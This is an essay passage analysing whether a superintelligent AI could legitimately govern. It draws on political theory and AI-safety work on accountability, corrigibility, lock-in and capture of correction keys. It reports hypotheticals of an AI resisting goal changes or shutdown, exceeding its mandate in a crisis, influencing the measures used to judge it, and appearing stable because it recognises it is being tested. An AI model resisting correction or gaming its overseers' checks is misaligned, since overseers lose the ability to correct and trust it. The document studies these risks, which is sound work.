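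AI weakens Dahl's doubts about whether a competent guardian could exist, because much of his argument depends on human failings. A superintelligence could know enough to govern, and it need not have a human ruler's vanity or greed. But people would have to establish that it was fit to rule before giving it power they couldn't take back, and an AI that was only pretending to be good might pass the same tests as one that really was.

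The philosopher David Estlund uses the term *expert/boss fallacy* for inferring that people have a right to command because they know best. Your doctor may know better than you what you should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to make you eat it. Because this objection doesn't depend on human failings, it would also apply to an AI that was never wrong.

Estlund doesn't rule out expert authority, though. In one of his examples, a flight attendant tells a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. Estlund thinks the passenger has a duty to obey even if he refuses to accept her authority, because that refusal would be wrong. A defender of the hopeful claim could say the same about people who reject the only thing able to stop an engineered plague. This is a good argument for some authority, but the flight attendant's authority is narrow and ends with the emergency, and the passengers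 can see the wreckage for themselves. The argument also fails if some less dangerous arrangement could stop the plague.

Joseph Raz's *service conception of authority* is the most favourable to an able ruler. Raz holds that a directive binds you if you would act on the reasons you already have more successfully by following it than by relying on your own judgement. You already have reason not to poison your family, so a food inspector who is good at detecting contamination can have authority over what you serve them, even if you don't understand the chemistry.

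This authority has limits that suit a restrained controller. It covers only matters on which the ruler does better than the subject would, and Raz suggests that a government's drug safety rules may not bind an expert pharmacologist. He later added that on some matters, deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing whom to marry is plausibly one of them, so a controller could have authority over pathogens but not over marriages.

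People would still have to find out whether the controller was serving them well. Rost reads Raz's account as applying only where people can judge the authority's record for themselves, and preventing rare disasters leaves very little evidence to judge by. Suppose the world would face a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year without a controller. Twenty years without a catastrophe would then be almost no evidence that the controller worked, because there would have been an 82 per cent chance of that anyway. Even if a good controller made catastrophe impossible, it would take nearly 300 years without one before that record was 20 times as likely under a good controller as under a useless one. If the annual risk were 10 per cent, it would take about 28 years.

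Rost adds that a superintelligence would change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it, and that it could predict and influence the measures people used to judge it. The superintelligence might be the only one able to tell whether those measures captured what people cared about. Citizens could judge it more easily on things that happen often, such as how many innocent people it detains. Raz's account therefore supports an able ruler best where results are frequent and visible, which the results of preventing catastrophe seldom are.

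### Six conditions for an AI in government

Rost's own approach is to list what any AI with a governing role would have to satisfy. He draws six conditions from political theory and AI safety research:

1. *Legitimacy.* The AI has a right to rule that people could accept for reasons they understand.
2. *Accountability.* People can see what it does, make it justify itself and impose consequences.
3. *Corrigibility.* Human institutions can correct it, suspend it or shut it down.
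4. *Non-domination.* The governed can effectively contest and direct what it does.
5. *Subsidiarity.* It handles only problems that lower levels of government cannot, and something keeps its remit from growing.
6. *Resilience.* If it fails or has to be switched off, the rest of government can carry on.

He treats each condition as necessary but admits that no existing body satisfies all six perfectly. To show that the conditions can be used to distinguish better arrangements from worse ones, he first applies each to an institution whose experts know more, but not overwhelmingly more, than the people they answer to.

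Central banks do well on accountability. Legislators give them control of monetary policy because politicians are often tempted to stimulate the economy even when that raises inflation. The banks publish minutes, their heads testify before legislatures, and politicians choose the next heads. Legislators can judge a bank's performance without being economists, because their staff can tell them whether it met its inflation target.

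Sentencing software has a weaker claim to legitimacy. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but required warnings about its limitations. The developer kept the program's workings secret, and later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers who were given very little information. The court in effect treated the program as an adviser and left the decision to the judge. That works as long as judges can still disagree with the software intelligently.

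Rost considers the Roman dictators as an example of corrigibility. In an emergency, the Senate gave a dictator full authority for at most six months. Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis within 16 days and resigned at once. But a dictator was no more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to resign, and would have suffered for refusing.

The European Union supplies two examples. Member states, the European Parliament and the courts can all check the European Commission, although critics say voters have too little chance to contest its policies. National parliaments can also object that a draft law deals with something they should decide. In 2012, 12 of them objected to a proposal on the right to collective action, and the Commission withdrew it. But the Commission said it withdrew the proposal because it lacked support among governments,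 and the rules would have let the Commission proceed despite the objections. Rost's example for resilience is financial regulation after the crash of 2007–2008, when governments added new layers of supervision but gave the new Financial Stability Board no enforcement powers.

Rost then imagines a superintelligence with a limited job, such as monitoring existential risks. A constitution restricts it to that job, lower levels of government keep all their other powers, people can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. He also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job. This arrangement is much more limited than a singleton, but it still fails four of the six conditions in ways he considers structural, because they come from the gap in ability or from relying on one AI rather than from gaps in current technology.

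| Condition | Problem for a superintelligent authority | What a solution would take |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens could not follow its reasons even with full access to them | New theory |
| Accountability | Overseers could not judge its explanations or be sure that penalties would work | Mostly technical progress |
| Corrigibility | It would have to accept limits that it could overcome | Technical progress, though Rost calls this contested |
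| Non-domination | It could interfere at will, whatever its formal limits | New theory |
| Subsidiarity | Its better performance would always be a reason to widen its remit | Better institutional design |
| Resilience | Everything would depend on one system | Better institutional design |

The AI's remit could widen in three ways. Legislatures might see how well it did its first job and vote to give it others. In a crisis, it might exceed its mandate, and people might approve afterwards because its actions had worked. Or the limits of the remit might be vague, since preventing pandemics touches on farming, travel and housing. Rost's remedies are a constitution that is hard to amend, crisis rules written in advance, and an independent body that decides what falls within the remit. For resilience, he suggests several AIs that check one another.

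Rost thinks legitimacy is harder because a superintelligence might be *incomprehensible*, not just *opaque*. COMPAS was opaque because a company kept it secret, and a court with enough power could have ordered the company to disclose how it worked. With a superintelligence, people might be able to inspect every step of its reasoning and still be unable to follow it. It would then be hard to say what justifying a decision to citizens meant. Rost also thinks Pettit never meant his account of non-domination to explain how people could contest the decisions of something far more capable than they are.

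A critic could say that Rost builds in the result by defining the AI as far beyond human understanding and then asking whether humans can understand it. Rost replies that he hasn't rigged his conditions, because existing bodies get varied results under them. But that shows only that ordinary institutions can meet the conditions. His better reply is that each failure might be due to either a fault in the arrangement or a limit in the theory, and that designers can sort the failures to find which ones they can work on. He also concedes that if the AI turned out to be merely opaque, legitimacy would become a technical problem too.

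### Why the checks would fail together

A central bank can be secretive and still have to face a legislative committee. If its answers mislead the committee, politicians can replace the bank's head. Each check partly makes up for weaknesses in the others. Rost argues that this stops working with a superintelligence, because every check requires its overseers to understand what it is doing. They need that understanding to make sense of its records, judge its explanations and know when to punish it.

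A made-up example shows how much it matters whether checks fail independently. Suppose that an institution faces three checks, and each misses a serious abuse 20 per cent of the time. If the checks fail independently, all three miss the abuse only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 cubed). Now suppose that each still misses 20 per cent overall, but that 15 per cent of the time the overseers can't understand the institution, so every check fails. All three then miss the abuse about 15 per cent of the time, nearly 19 times as often, and adding more checks of the same kind would hardly lower that figure.

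A check that doesn't require understanding would help more. One example is a fixed expiry date for the AI's mandate, because people could tell from the date alone that the mandate had run out, though they would still need some way to make the AI stop.

### Whether people have to understand their rulers

Rost's argument assumes that governors and governed must be roughly comparable in understanding. This is false if it means that every citizen must be able to follow the government's reasoning. Few voters could follow a central bank's economic models. Voters can still hold the bank to account because other economists understand the models, and some of them work for opposition parties or newspapers that would gain from exposing a mistake. Accountability therefore seems to need somebody who understands the ruler, has a reason to tell the public and can persuade people that the warning is true.

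People can also check some things they could never have worked out themselves. Finding a mathematical proof may take a genius, but a simple program can check one written in a formal language. Similarly, a controller that closed a laboratory might have to produce the pathogen it claimed to have found there. This wouldn't work for decisions that depend on long-range forecasts or weighing one value against another. And if the controller could act only on reasons that people could check, it would lose some of the ability it was put in charge for.

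Citizens might close the gap with AI advisers of their own. Rost leaves multi-agent arrangements for separate treatment, but he suspects that any workable proposal would need several superintelligences that check one another. Suppose the chemist whose pesticide laboratory the controller closed has a lawyer whose AI is as capable as the controller. The AI reads the controller's records and reports that inspectors contaminated the sample after collecting it. The lawyer can't follow the whole analysis, but she can ask a laboratory run by people to test the sealed duplicate sample.

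This could restore a good deal of accountability if the adviser were nearly as capable as the controller and had access to its records. The gatekeeper described earlier would make such a capable adviser impossible, since its one job is to stop anybody from creating another superintelligence. A controller could supply weaker advisers or copies of itself, but copies would probably share its mistakes and might side with it.

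The adviser would also have to be loyal, and people who can't judge the controller can't easily judge the adviser either. Competing advisers would help if one could expose another's lie by pointing to something people could check, such as the sealed duplicate. They would help less if they had learned from the same data. "Artificial Hivemind" found that models from different companies already give rather similar answers to open-ended questions.

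Even perfect advisers could only help citizens understand what the controller had done. The chemist might learn exactly how it had wronged her and still not get her laboratory back. To enforce the finding, the citizens or their advisers would need the power to make the controller obey. They would then share supreme power with it, and there might no longer be a singleton.

### Terms for a project that might rule the world

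The terms on which people build a controller matter a lot, because it would be so hard to check once it ruled. In a Forethought note, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest some terms for an AGI project that might turn into a world government. They hold these views weakly, and consider only which terms the prospect of world government makes more desirable, not which would be best overall.

They would want governments to run the project, because corporate governance has not been designed or tested for controlling political power. Even a company that followed its own rules would leave the world under the control of its largest shareholders. Governments would also probably intervene in a private project eventually, and might do so hastily and without involving other countries.

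They prefer several governments to one, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. But they would restrict the project to a coalition of democracies, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up enough power for a global democracy and might proceed alone if others insisted. Another reason is that global voting might bring in more support for authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join such a project.

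MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that most of the benefit comes from avoiding autocracy. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people takes eight tenfold increases, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. But counting this way gives the step from one ruler to ten the same value as the step from 800 million people to 8 billion. They are interested in how many moral outlooks would shape the future, and a group of 800 million may already contain most of them, but leaving out the other 7.2 billion people could still be unfair.

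Votes in the coalition would be *weighted* to give larger countries more. With one vote per country, people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power as a person in the United States. Each country's share of the votes would also be *fixed*, because AGI could allow very fast population growth through digital citizens or artificial wombs and robot carers. Suppose two countries start with 100 million citizens each, and one grows to a billion. With one vote per person, the growing country would go from half of the votes to 91 per cent. With fixed votes it would still have half, but each of its citizens would have a tenth of the voting power of a citizen in the other country. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this tension but don't resolve it.

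They would make the arrangement temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years, because people would design a better world government after more thought and with AI's help. Their precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, whose members began with interim terms in 1964 and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973. The precedent is encouraging but not very close, because Intelsat's members could have built their own satellites if the talks had failed, whereas members of a coalition with a decisive strategic advantage might have nowhere else to go. Whoever benefited most from the interim terms would also have the least reason to replace them.

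Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. MacAskill and Hadshar include this partly because frightened outsiders might attack or sabotage the project. A person in an excluded country could still object that the coalition would be democratic only for its members. She would live under a power she couldn't vote for or against, and her country might have been excluded because of a dictator she hadn't chosen either. The benefits wouldn't answer her objection, because a power can be generous to people who have no say over it.

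The reassurances are the weakest part of the plan. A promise is credible when whoever made it would suffer for breaking it, and a coalition that no one can challenge would suffer little. Outsiders might keep some leverage if they made an essential part of the chips, but only until the coalition learned to make it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) makes a similar point about a project run by the United States alone in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She says the project's leaders should plan to use a decisive advantage without violence and without violating adversaries' sovereignty, but that this may prove impossible, in which case they should be ready to turn to diplomacy.

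Her main proposals are checks inside such a project. Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model or give an existing one more permissions. A team separate from the managers would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. Staff could raise concerns through a representative who kept their names secret, and both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Another division would prepare for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.

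These checks would make it harder to hide a problem, because a would-be dictator would have to get past several groups with different jobs. But they would work only while the law could be enforced. A president with an army of obedient AI systems could ignore both the board and Congress, so the checks would have to stop the president before the project produced such an army. The board's members would also be chosen for their technical knowledge, so they might be good at spotting a dangerous model but would have no special claim to speak for the public.

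### Rules that developers have set for their own AI

No AI controller exists yet, but some developers have already written rules on whether their AI may help people gain power. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. In a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review essay, the document compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". If AI replaced soldiers and officials, their ability to refuse orders would no longer protect against coups, but an AI that refused could restore some of that protection.

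To judge whether people hold power "illegitimately", the constitution suggests considering whether they gained it by a fair process, whether others can contest or undo it, and whether its holders use it openly. By the second test, a controller that nobody could overrule would look illegitimate however well it behaved.

Anthropic also tells Claude not to deceive people or influence them by bypassing their reasoning, and to be careful about promoting its own views because it talks to so many people. These rules matter for accountability because people can't correct an AI that misleads them about what it is doing.

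The constitution works mainly through training, which Anthropic controls. A chief executive who wanted help with a coup wouldn't have to persuade Claude, because the company could train another model that didn't object. Employees might refuse to train it or tell the public, but the constitution gives outsiders no power to stop the training. Lawfare objects to the name "constitution" because a political constitution limits the rulers to protect the ruled, whereas Anthropic wrote this one with Claude as its main audience.

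thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that the rules for amending it are also unsettled, but thinks it is much too early to make amendments difficult. That is reasonable for a document whose authors expect to find mistakes in it, though a rule against seizing power protects people less if the people it restrains can easily change it. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a post on LessWrong, complains that it is very unclear what Claude should do if the people directing it are illegitimate. When Claude disagrees with Anthropic, it may at most refuse to take part. The post points out that this limit doesn't apply if, say, Claude has strong reason to believe that Russian mercenaries have stolen it.

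In the "red-line principles" of its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promises that nobody will use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, and that it won't allow their use to manipulate people on a large scale, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. Taken literally, the ban on mass surveillance would stop OpenAI's models from running anything like Bostrom's freedom tags. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, and the list of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not mention the red lines.

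OpenAI relies less on the model's own judgement than Anthropic does. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality very broadly. Relying less on the model's judgement avoids the danger of an AI blocking a lawful government because it has misjudged who is legitimate, but it depends more on the company's willingness to keep its word. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI has also publicly opposed concentrating power in a few companies, although it is one of the companies most likely to gain such power.

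Both companies have made it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise. A company that broke one might lose customers, staff or a lawsuit for deceiving the public. Those risks would do little to deter someone who expected to control the world before the lawsuit reached court.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is more dramatic than the contents, because an executive order issued the same day told officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. As Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it, the accord is a single page, and the companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

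- internal controls on dangerous capabilities, including controls that keep models from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the findings.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it is not a new law and doesn't establish a common auditor or a single way of testing models. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that this leaves a large gap, because the signatories didn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them, or leave the biggest risks out of the assessment.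 The gap is real, although Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

The companies have since met administration officials, on 3 December, and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees review their compliance by the same day. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and that they stressed the need for auditing standards. If they write good ones, that would deal with part of Desai's objection, but the companies would be helping to set the standards for their own audits.

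The dates make it easier to see whether the companies are doing what they said. But the companies still face no stated penalty for missing a deadline or ignoring an auditor, and the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. In the terms Rost uses for central banks, the companies have promised some transparency and will have to explain themselves to somebody, but nobody outside the companies has gained a way to punish or replace them.

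The accord's controls also deal more with how models behave than with who gives them orders. A company would pass an audit if its model never hacked anything without permission and reliably followed instructions. But a chief executive or president planning to seize power would want a model with those same qualities, and the president's administration is the other party to the accord.

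## Whether the limits would hold over time

A controller with good limits would have to keep them for as long as it ruled, which might be centuries. If nothing can change the controller, any mistake in its goals is permanent. Writers on AI call this *lock-in*, meaning that nobody inside or outside a regime can alter it or its values any longer. But if something can change the controller, people are safe only until a change goes wrong.

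Some writers think the main danger is that AI could keep a regime in power almost forever. Others think it is collapse, because no single ruler, human or machine, could stay intact for long.

### What a world without neighbours loses

When a state goes bad, other states limit the damage. Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would face no such outside pressures. A country with a ruinous economic system, by contrast, may fall behind its competitors, which may invade or intervene. New technology reaches it from abroad. Its people can leave, and those who stay can see that others live better. By 1961 roughly three million people had left East Germany for the West, and the government built a wall to keep the rest in.

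The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* raises the same objection to a world government, whose citizens could not "vote with their feet". It adds that voter ignorance would be a bigger problem under such a government than it already is in nation states. Even in a democracy, then, people would have to rely more on elections to correct the government's mistakes, and they would have no other country to compare their own with.

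Bostrom also mentions two lesser disadvantages. Extra layers of bureaucracy might make some singletons inefficient. Trying to create one by force could be costly and dangerous if other powers could fight back, though he notes that trying to prevent one could be costly too. He thinks the main disadvantage is worse because a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge.

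### Why totalitarian regimes have ended so far

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether the worst regimes of the 20th century were bound to be short-lived, and concluded that they could have lasted much longer. He calls a state totalitarian if it tries to remake human nature, whereas an ordinary dictatorship mostly tries to stay in power.

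Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. In the Soviet Union and China, the dictator died and his successors relented. Stalin and Mao were very secure while millions starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good, so Caplan rejects the idea that these systems simply proved unworkable. The new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan thinks the most important reason was that they could see people in freer countries living richer and happier lives.

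A regime could try to keep this knowledge from its future leaders by cutting off contact with the outside world. But it would then miss out on foreign ideas, and might eventually fall so far behind that its neighbours could easily remove it. A totalitarian world state would escape this problem, because its leaders would have no freer country to envy and it could stagnate without a rival overtaking it.

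Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last for 1,000 years or more. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that these figures involve a lot of guesswork, and he wrote in a post for Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect.

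His reasoning is more useful than his numbers because it identifies succession as the weak point. He expected better surveillance to add little, since the secret police were already good enough. He thought the main threat to such a regime was a hidden sceptic rising to the top. An AI controller doesn't die of old age, so it may never need an heir. Human rulers could also replace doubtful officials with machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones.

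Human regimes already try to avoid contests for the leadership. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2011) examined 258 non-monarchic rulers who held power after the Second World War. Where no party had previously selected a ruler, elites accepted the ruler's son as heir, which fits the theory that they feared a struggle among themselves. Replacing an AI with an exact copy would avoid even the differences between a father and his son.

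80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* considers permanent tyranny fairly unlikely, because a regime would have to solve serious technical problems and overcome resistance at home and abroad. It also warns that somebody could capture the institutions set up to police dangerous technologies. Caplan goes further and says that fear of other disasters could be the excuse for uniting the world, and that unification might be the greater threat. But he accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action. His warning is therefore strongest against proposals for a controller to deal with dangers that may not exist.

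### How to keep a goal for a million years

In "AGI and Lock-in", Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to store very detailed goals without losing any information, and to build institutions that faithfully pursued them for millions of years unless something outside stopped them. A human constitution depends on how each new generation reads it, but an institution made of AI could store the mind its founders trusted and start a fresh copy whenever somebody needed to know what the founders would have wanted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends "AGI and Lock-in" as the best extended discussion of the subject.

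Stored data decays, but comparing copies can repair it. Suppose a controller keeps five copies of its goals, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong in a given year. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies are. There are 10 ways to pick three copies out of five, so the chance of exactly three errors that year is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or about one in 100,000. Including the chances of four and five errors barely changes the total.

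If the controller compares its five copies every year and restores any that disagree with the majority, the chance of losing the original goals within a century is about 0.1 per cent. If it never compared them, each copy would have a 63 per cent chance of being wrong after a century, and there would be a 74 per cent chance that most were wrong. Even with yearly comparisons, five copies would not be enough for a million years, but 11 would reduce the risk over that period to about 0.04 per cent.

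These results depend on the copies failing independently. If one faulty update has a one-in-1,000 chance of damaging all the copies at once, that risk is 100 times as large as the risk that remains after voting, and adding copies would not reduce it.

Voting also can't correct an error that every copy shared from the start. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a hypothetical in which developers trained powerful AI systems in the 1960s, with moral defects that many people at the time would not have noticed. American psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Five perfect copies of a controller trained in 1965 might have held that view forever.

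An AI could also keep the wording of its goals without knowing how to apply them. If it stored its goals separately from its other knowledge, they would be easy to preserve while it went on learning. Nobody knows how to separate the two cleanly in today's neural networks, so preserving the goals might mean freezing the whole mind, which would then know nothing about later events. Somebody would have to brief it on what had changed, and a slanted briefing could lead it to the wrong answer even if the mind itself was uncorrupted.

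A controller could preserve its values by banning every line of thought that might change them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention this as an extreme measure that would halt progress in philosophy. It might also hold back technology, because new inventions raise philosophical questions. If people learned to copy human minds into computers, a controller that refused to think about whether the copies were people would not know whether to protect them.

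Goertzel (2024) discusses both *goal stability*, where the top-level goals of an AI system that rewrites itself stay fixed, and *moderated goal evolution*, where they can change within limits. The latter leaves some room for moral progress. But even if each change is moderate, a long series of them could take a controller's goals very far from where they began over 500 years.

Values could also get stuck without anyone planning it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a loop in which institutions influence people, people influence AI, and AI influences institutions. In the model, each turn of the loop slows change further, and the resulting values may be harder to change than one person's fixed habits. Fixed values spread furthest in the model when they reach people with many connections. A controller that everybody consulted would have more connections than anyone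 else, though the model can't establish how strong this effect would be in a real society.

### The argument that a singleton would fall apart

In *God Hates Singletons*, a 2023 essay in Palladium, Wolf Tivy argues that a permanent ruler of this kind is impossible. He assumes for the sake of argument that its builders succeed in making a friendly, humble AI, but he doubts it could stay that way while it transformed the world.

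He argues, in part, that values lose their meaning because they succeed. His example is liberty in the United States, which he thinks was a clear idea in the 18th century and has since become partly ambiguous, futile or harmful. A controller told to protect persons might face a much more severe version of this problem once minds could merge or split. People cope by letting their values shift, but a controller that must keep its limits can't safely do that.

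Tivy also expects factions to form. A ruler of the whole world has to divide up its work, and each division acquires its own interests, as armies, industries and intelligence agencies do now. Some questions can be settled only by trial. If the controller couldn't tell whether an industrial or a more organic kind of technology was better, it might have to build both on a large scale. The two systems would then compete for land and materials, even if they agreed about ultimate values.

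States usually hold their factions together against an outside enemy, but a singleton would not have one. Tivy therefore expects its parts to compete for independence and sometimes fight, and in a war they would drop any commitment that did not help them win.

If Tivy is right, the limits might disappear long before the controller's power did, which is a more serious problem for the hopeful claim than instability alone. Keeping a promise to leave people alone uses resources without helping a faction win, so a faction that broke the promise would have an advantage. Tivy expects AGI, if it works, to cause human extinction.

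His account of factions is plausible for parts that want to survive for their own sake. It is less convincing for parts that care only about a shared goal, since one of them could give up its resources, or even shut down, whenever that served the goal. The cells of a human body mostly cooperate for decades without needing a common enemy, although cancer shows that their cooperation can eventually fail.

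### What Gödel and Löb rule out

Tivy thinks mathematics may make stable self-government impossible in principle. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem limits what such a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. If it can prove "if *P* is provable in this system, then *P* is true", it can already prove *P*. So it can't prove that statement for every *P*, because it could then prove anything, including falsehoods.

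Löb's theorem is an obstacle to one kind of guarantee. Suppose a controller will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely, and suppose the successor also acts on proofs in the same formal system. The controller would have to prove that whatever its successor proves to be safe really is safe, and the theorem prevents that. It could give the successor a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

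The theorems limit what a system can prove about itself, but a system can be stable without a proof that it is. Mathematicians can't prove the consistency of arithmetic from within arithmetic, yet its results don't change from year to year. Tivy also cites the halting problem, which rules out a general method for telling whether any given program will ever stop, but programmers still prove that particular programs do. A controller can compare five files and restore the one that differs without a proof about its own reasoning.

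Löb's theorem can help AI systems cooperate, although Tivy suggests that these results defeat attempts to build systems that prove they will cooperate with each other. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a 2014 paper by Patrick LaVictoire, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues, describes two programs that can read each other's code. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Let *P* be "both cooperate". If *P* has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true. The formal system the programs use can prove this conditional statement, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *P*, and both programs do cooperate. The example is artificially simple, and nobody can analyse a large neural network this way, but it shows that the theorem does not make conflict between divided minds inevitable.

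Tivy adds that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on the problem for about 20 years, failed to find a design with provably stable goals. That is good evidence that such a proof is hard to get, which matters to anyone who wants certainty before giving an AI control of the world. But it doesn't show that a controller without a proof would have unstable goals.

### The evidence from human states

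The historical evidence is mixed. After Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, civil conflict grew worse, and the Roman historian Sallust blamed the loss of a feared enemy. This fits Tivy's theory well, but the Soviet collapse fits it badly, because it happened while the country faced a powerful rival. According to Caplan, the comparison with freer countries helped bring the Soviet Union down.

A commenter on Caplan's 2005 Econlib preview of his chapter suggested ancient Egypt as a state that lasted for thousands of years because it faced little outside pressure to change. But Egypt split apart several times in that period, and foreigners sometimes ruled it, so it is a better example of a political order that people kept restoring than of one that lasted without interruption.

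Tivy is right that no large institution has kept its values fixed for very long. But every state so far has depended on people who grew old, had families to favour and couldn't read one another's minds. Their failures are weak evidence of what exact copies of one AI could do. They also don't show that the copies would succeed, so nobody building a controller today could count on its values either to last or to decay.

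### Correction and capture

The natural response to the dilemma is to make the controller corrigible, so that people can correct it or shut it down. An AI with fixed goals would not be corrigible by default. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains, a rational paperclip maximiser would try to stop anyone from changing its goals, because with different goals it would make fewer paperclips.

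Designers have tried to remove an AI's motive to resist shutdown. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues examined an AI that expects to achieve its goals equally well whether or not someone shuts it down. It would have no reason to disable its off switch, but also no reason to keep the switch working or build one into its successors.

Making an AI more predictable may also make it harder to correct. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that an AI's identity may consolidate, either because its developers want this or as an unplanned result of training. A consolidated AI would be more consistent and harder to trick, but any loophole in its rules could become fixed too. Developers might not notice that consolidation had happened, since an AI can seem stable because it recognises that it is being tested.

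Even if designers build a controller that reliably accepts correction, someone must have the authority to correct it, and whoever takes that person's place gains control of the world. Making the controller impossible to redirect would prevent this kind of capture, but it would also leave people unable to correct its mistakes.

Designers could divide the power to correct the controller among, say, seven people who each hold a key. Suppose each keyholder has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling under the control of somebody who wants to misuse the controller. When the controller needs correcting, each has an independent 70 per cent chance of seeing this and agreeing to correct it.

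| Keys needed for a change | Chance that a captor controls enough keys | Chance that a needed correction goes through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 65% |
| 7 | 1 in 10 million | 8% |

The risks to the seven keyholders would probably not be independent, which weakens the case for requiring four keys as a compromise. A president who could threaten one keyholder could usually threaten all seven, and so could the controller. A better rule might let any two keyholders pause the controller but require six to change its goals. This would work for most AI systems, but pausing the controller would suspend everyone's protection, so a group with a hidden weapon would need to capture only two keyholders before attacking.

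Capture is also harder to undo than an honest mistake, because a captor would probably start by ordering the controller to ignore everybody else. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a controller starts with a serious mistake. While it stays open to correction, people have a 5 per cent chance each year of fixing that mistake, and somebody has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of capturing the controller for good. If its makers seal it against all change on the first day, the chance that it is permanently bad is 20 per cent. If they wait 15 years, the chance falls to about 16 per cent. It rises to 23 per cent if they wait 50 years and 39 per cent if they wait a century, almost all of it from capture.

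With these numbers, the makers should keep the controller open for about 15 years and then seal it. If the yearly risk of capture were above about 1.25 per cent, they should seal it at once. Nobody could measure that risk in advance, and even the best choice in this example leaves about a one-in-six chance of a permanent disaster.

The limits would also have to carry over to each of the AI's successors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could assure other countries that its AI would never help it override their sovereignty. The AI might refuse to give such help, and also refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same guarantee. If each generation passed on the guarantee with 99 per cent reliability, the guarantee would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations. Comparing copies would not help, because each successor is meant to be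 different. The paper also notes that people usually want to be able to change an AI's goals to prevent accidents, and that a technique for locking in good principles could lock in malicious ones.

### Time limits and handovers

A controller could rule for a fixed term, getting humanity through a dangerous period and then giving up its power, as Goertzel's AI Nanny would after 200 years at most. This seems to avoid both permanent rule and capture. But if the dangers hadn't passed by then, ending its rule would bring back the threats that had justified it, and a controller that cared about preventing catastrophe would have a good reason to ask for more time.

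Human governments often give in to this reason. When the United States Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020. The expiry date forced Congress to keep voting, but no provision ended until more than 14 years after that date. In that case, too, the people voting on renewal could still refuse it.

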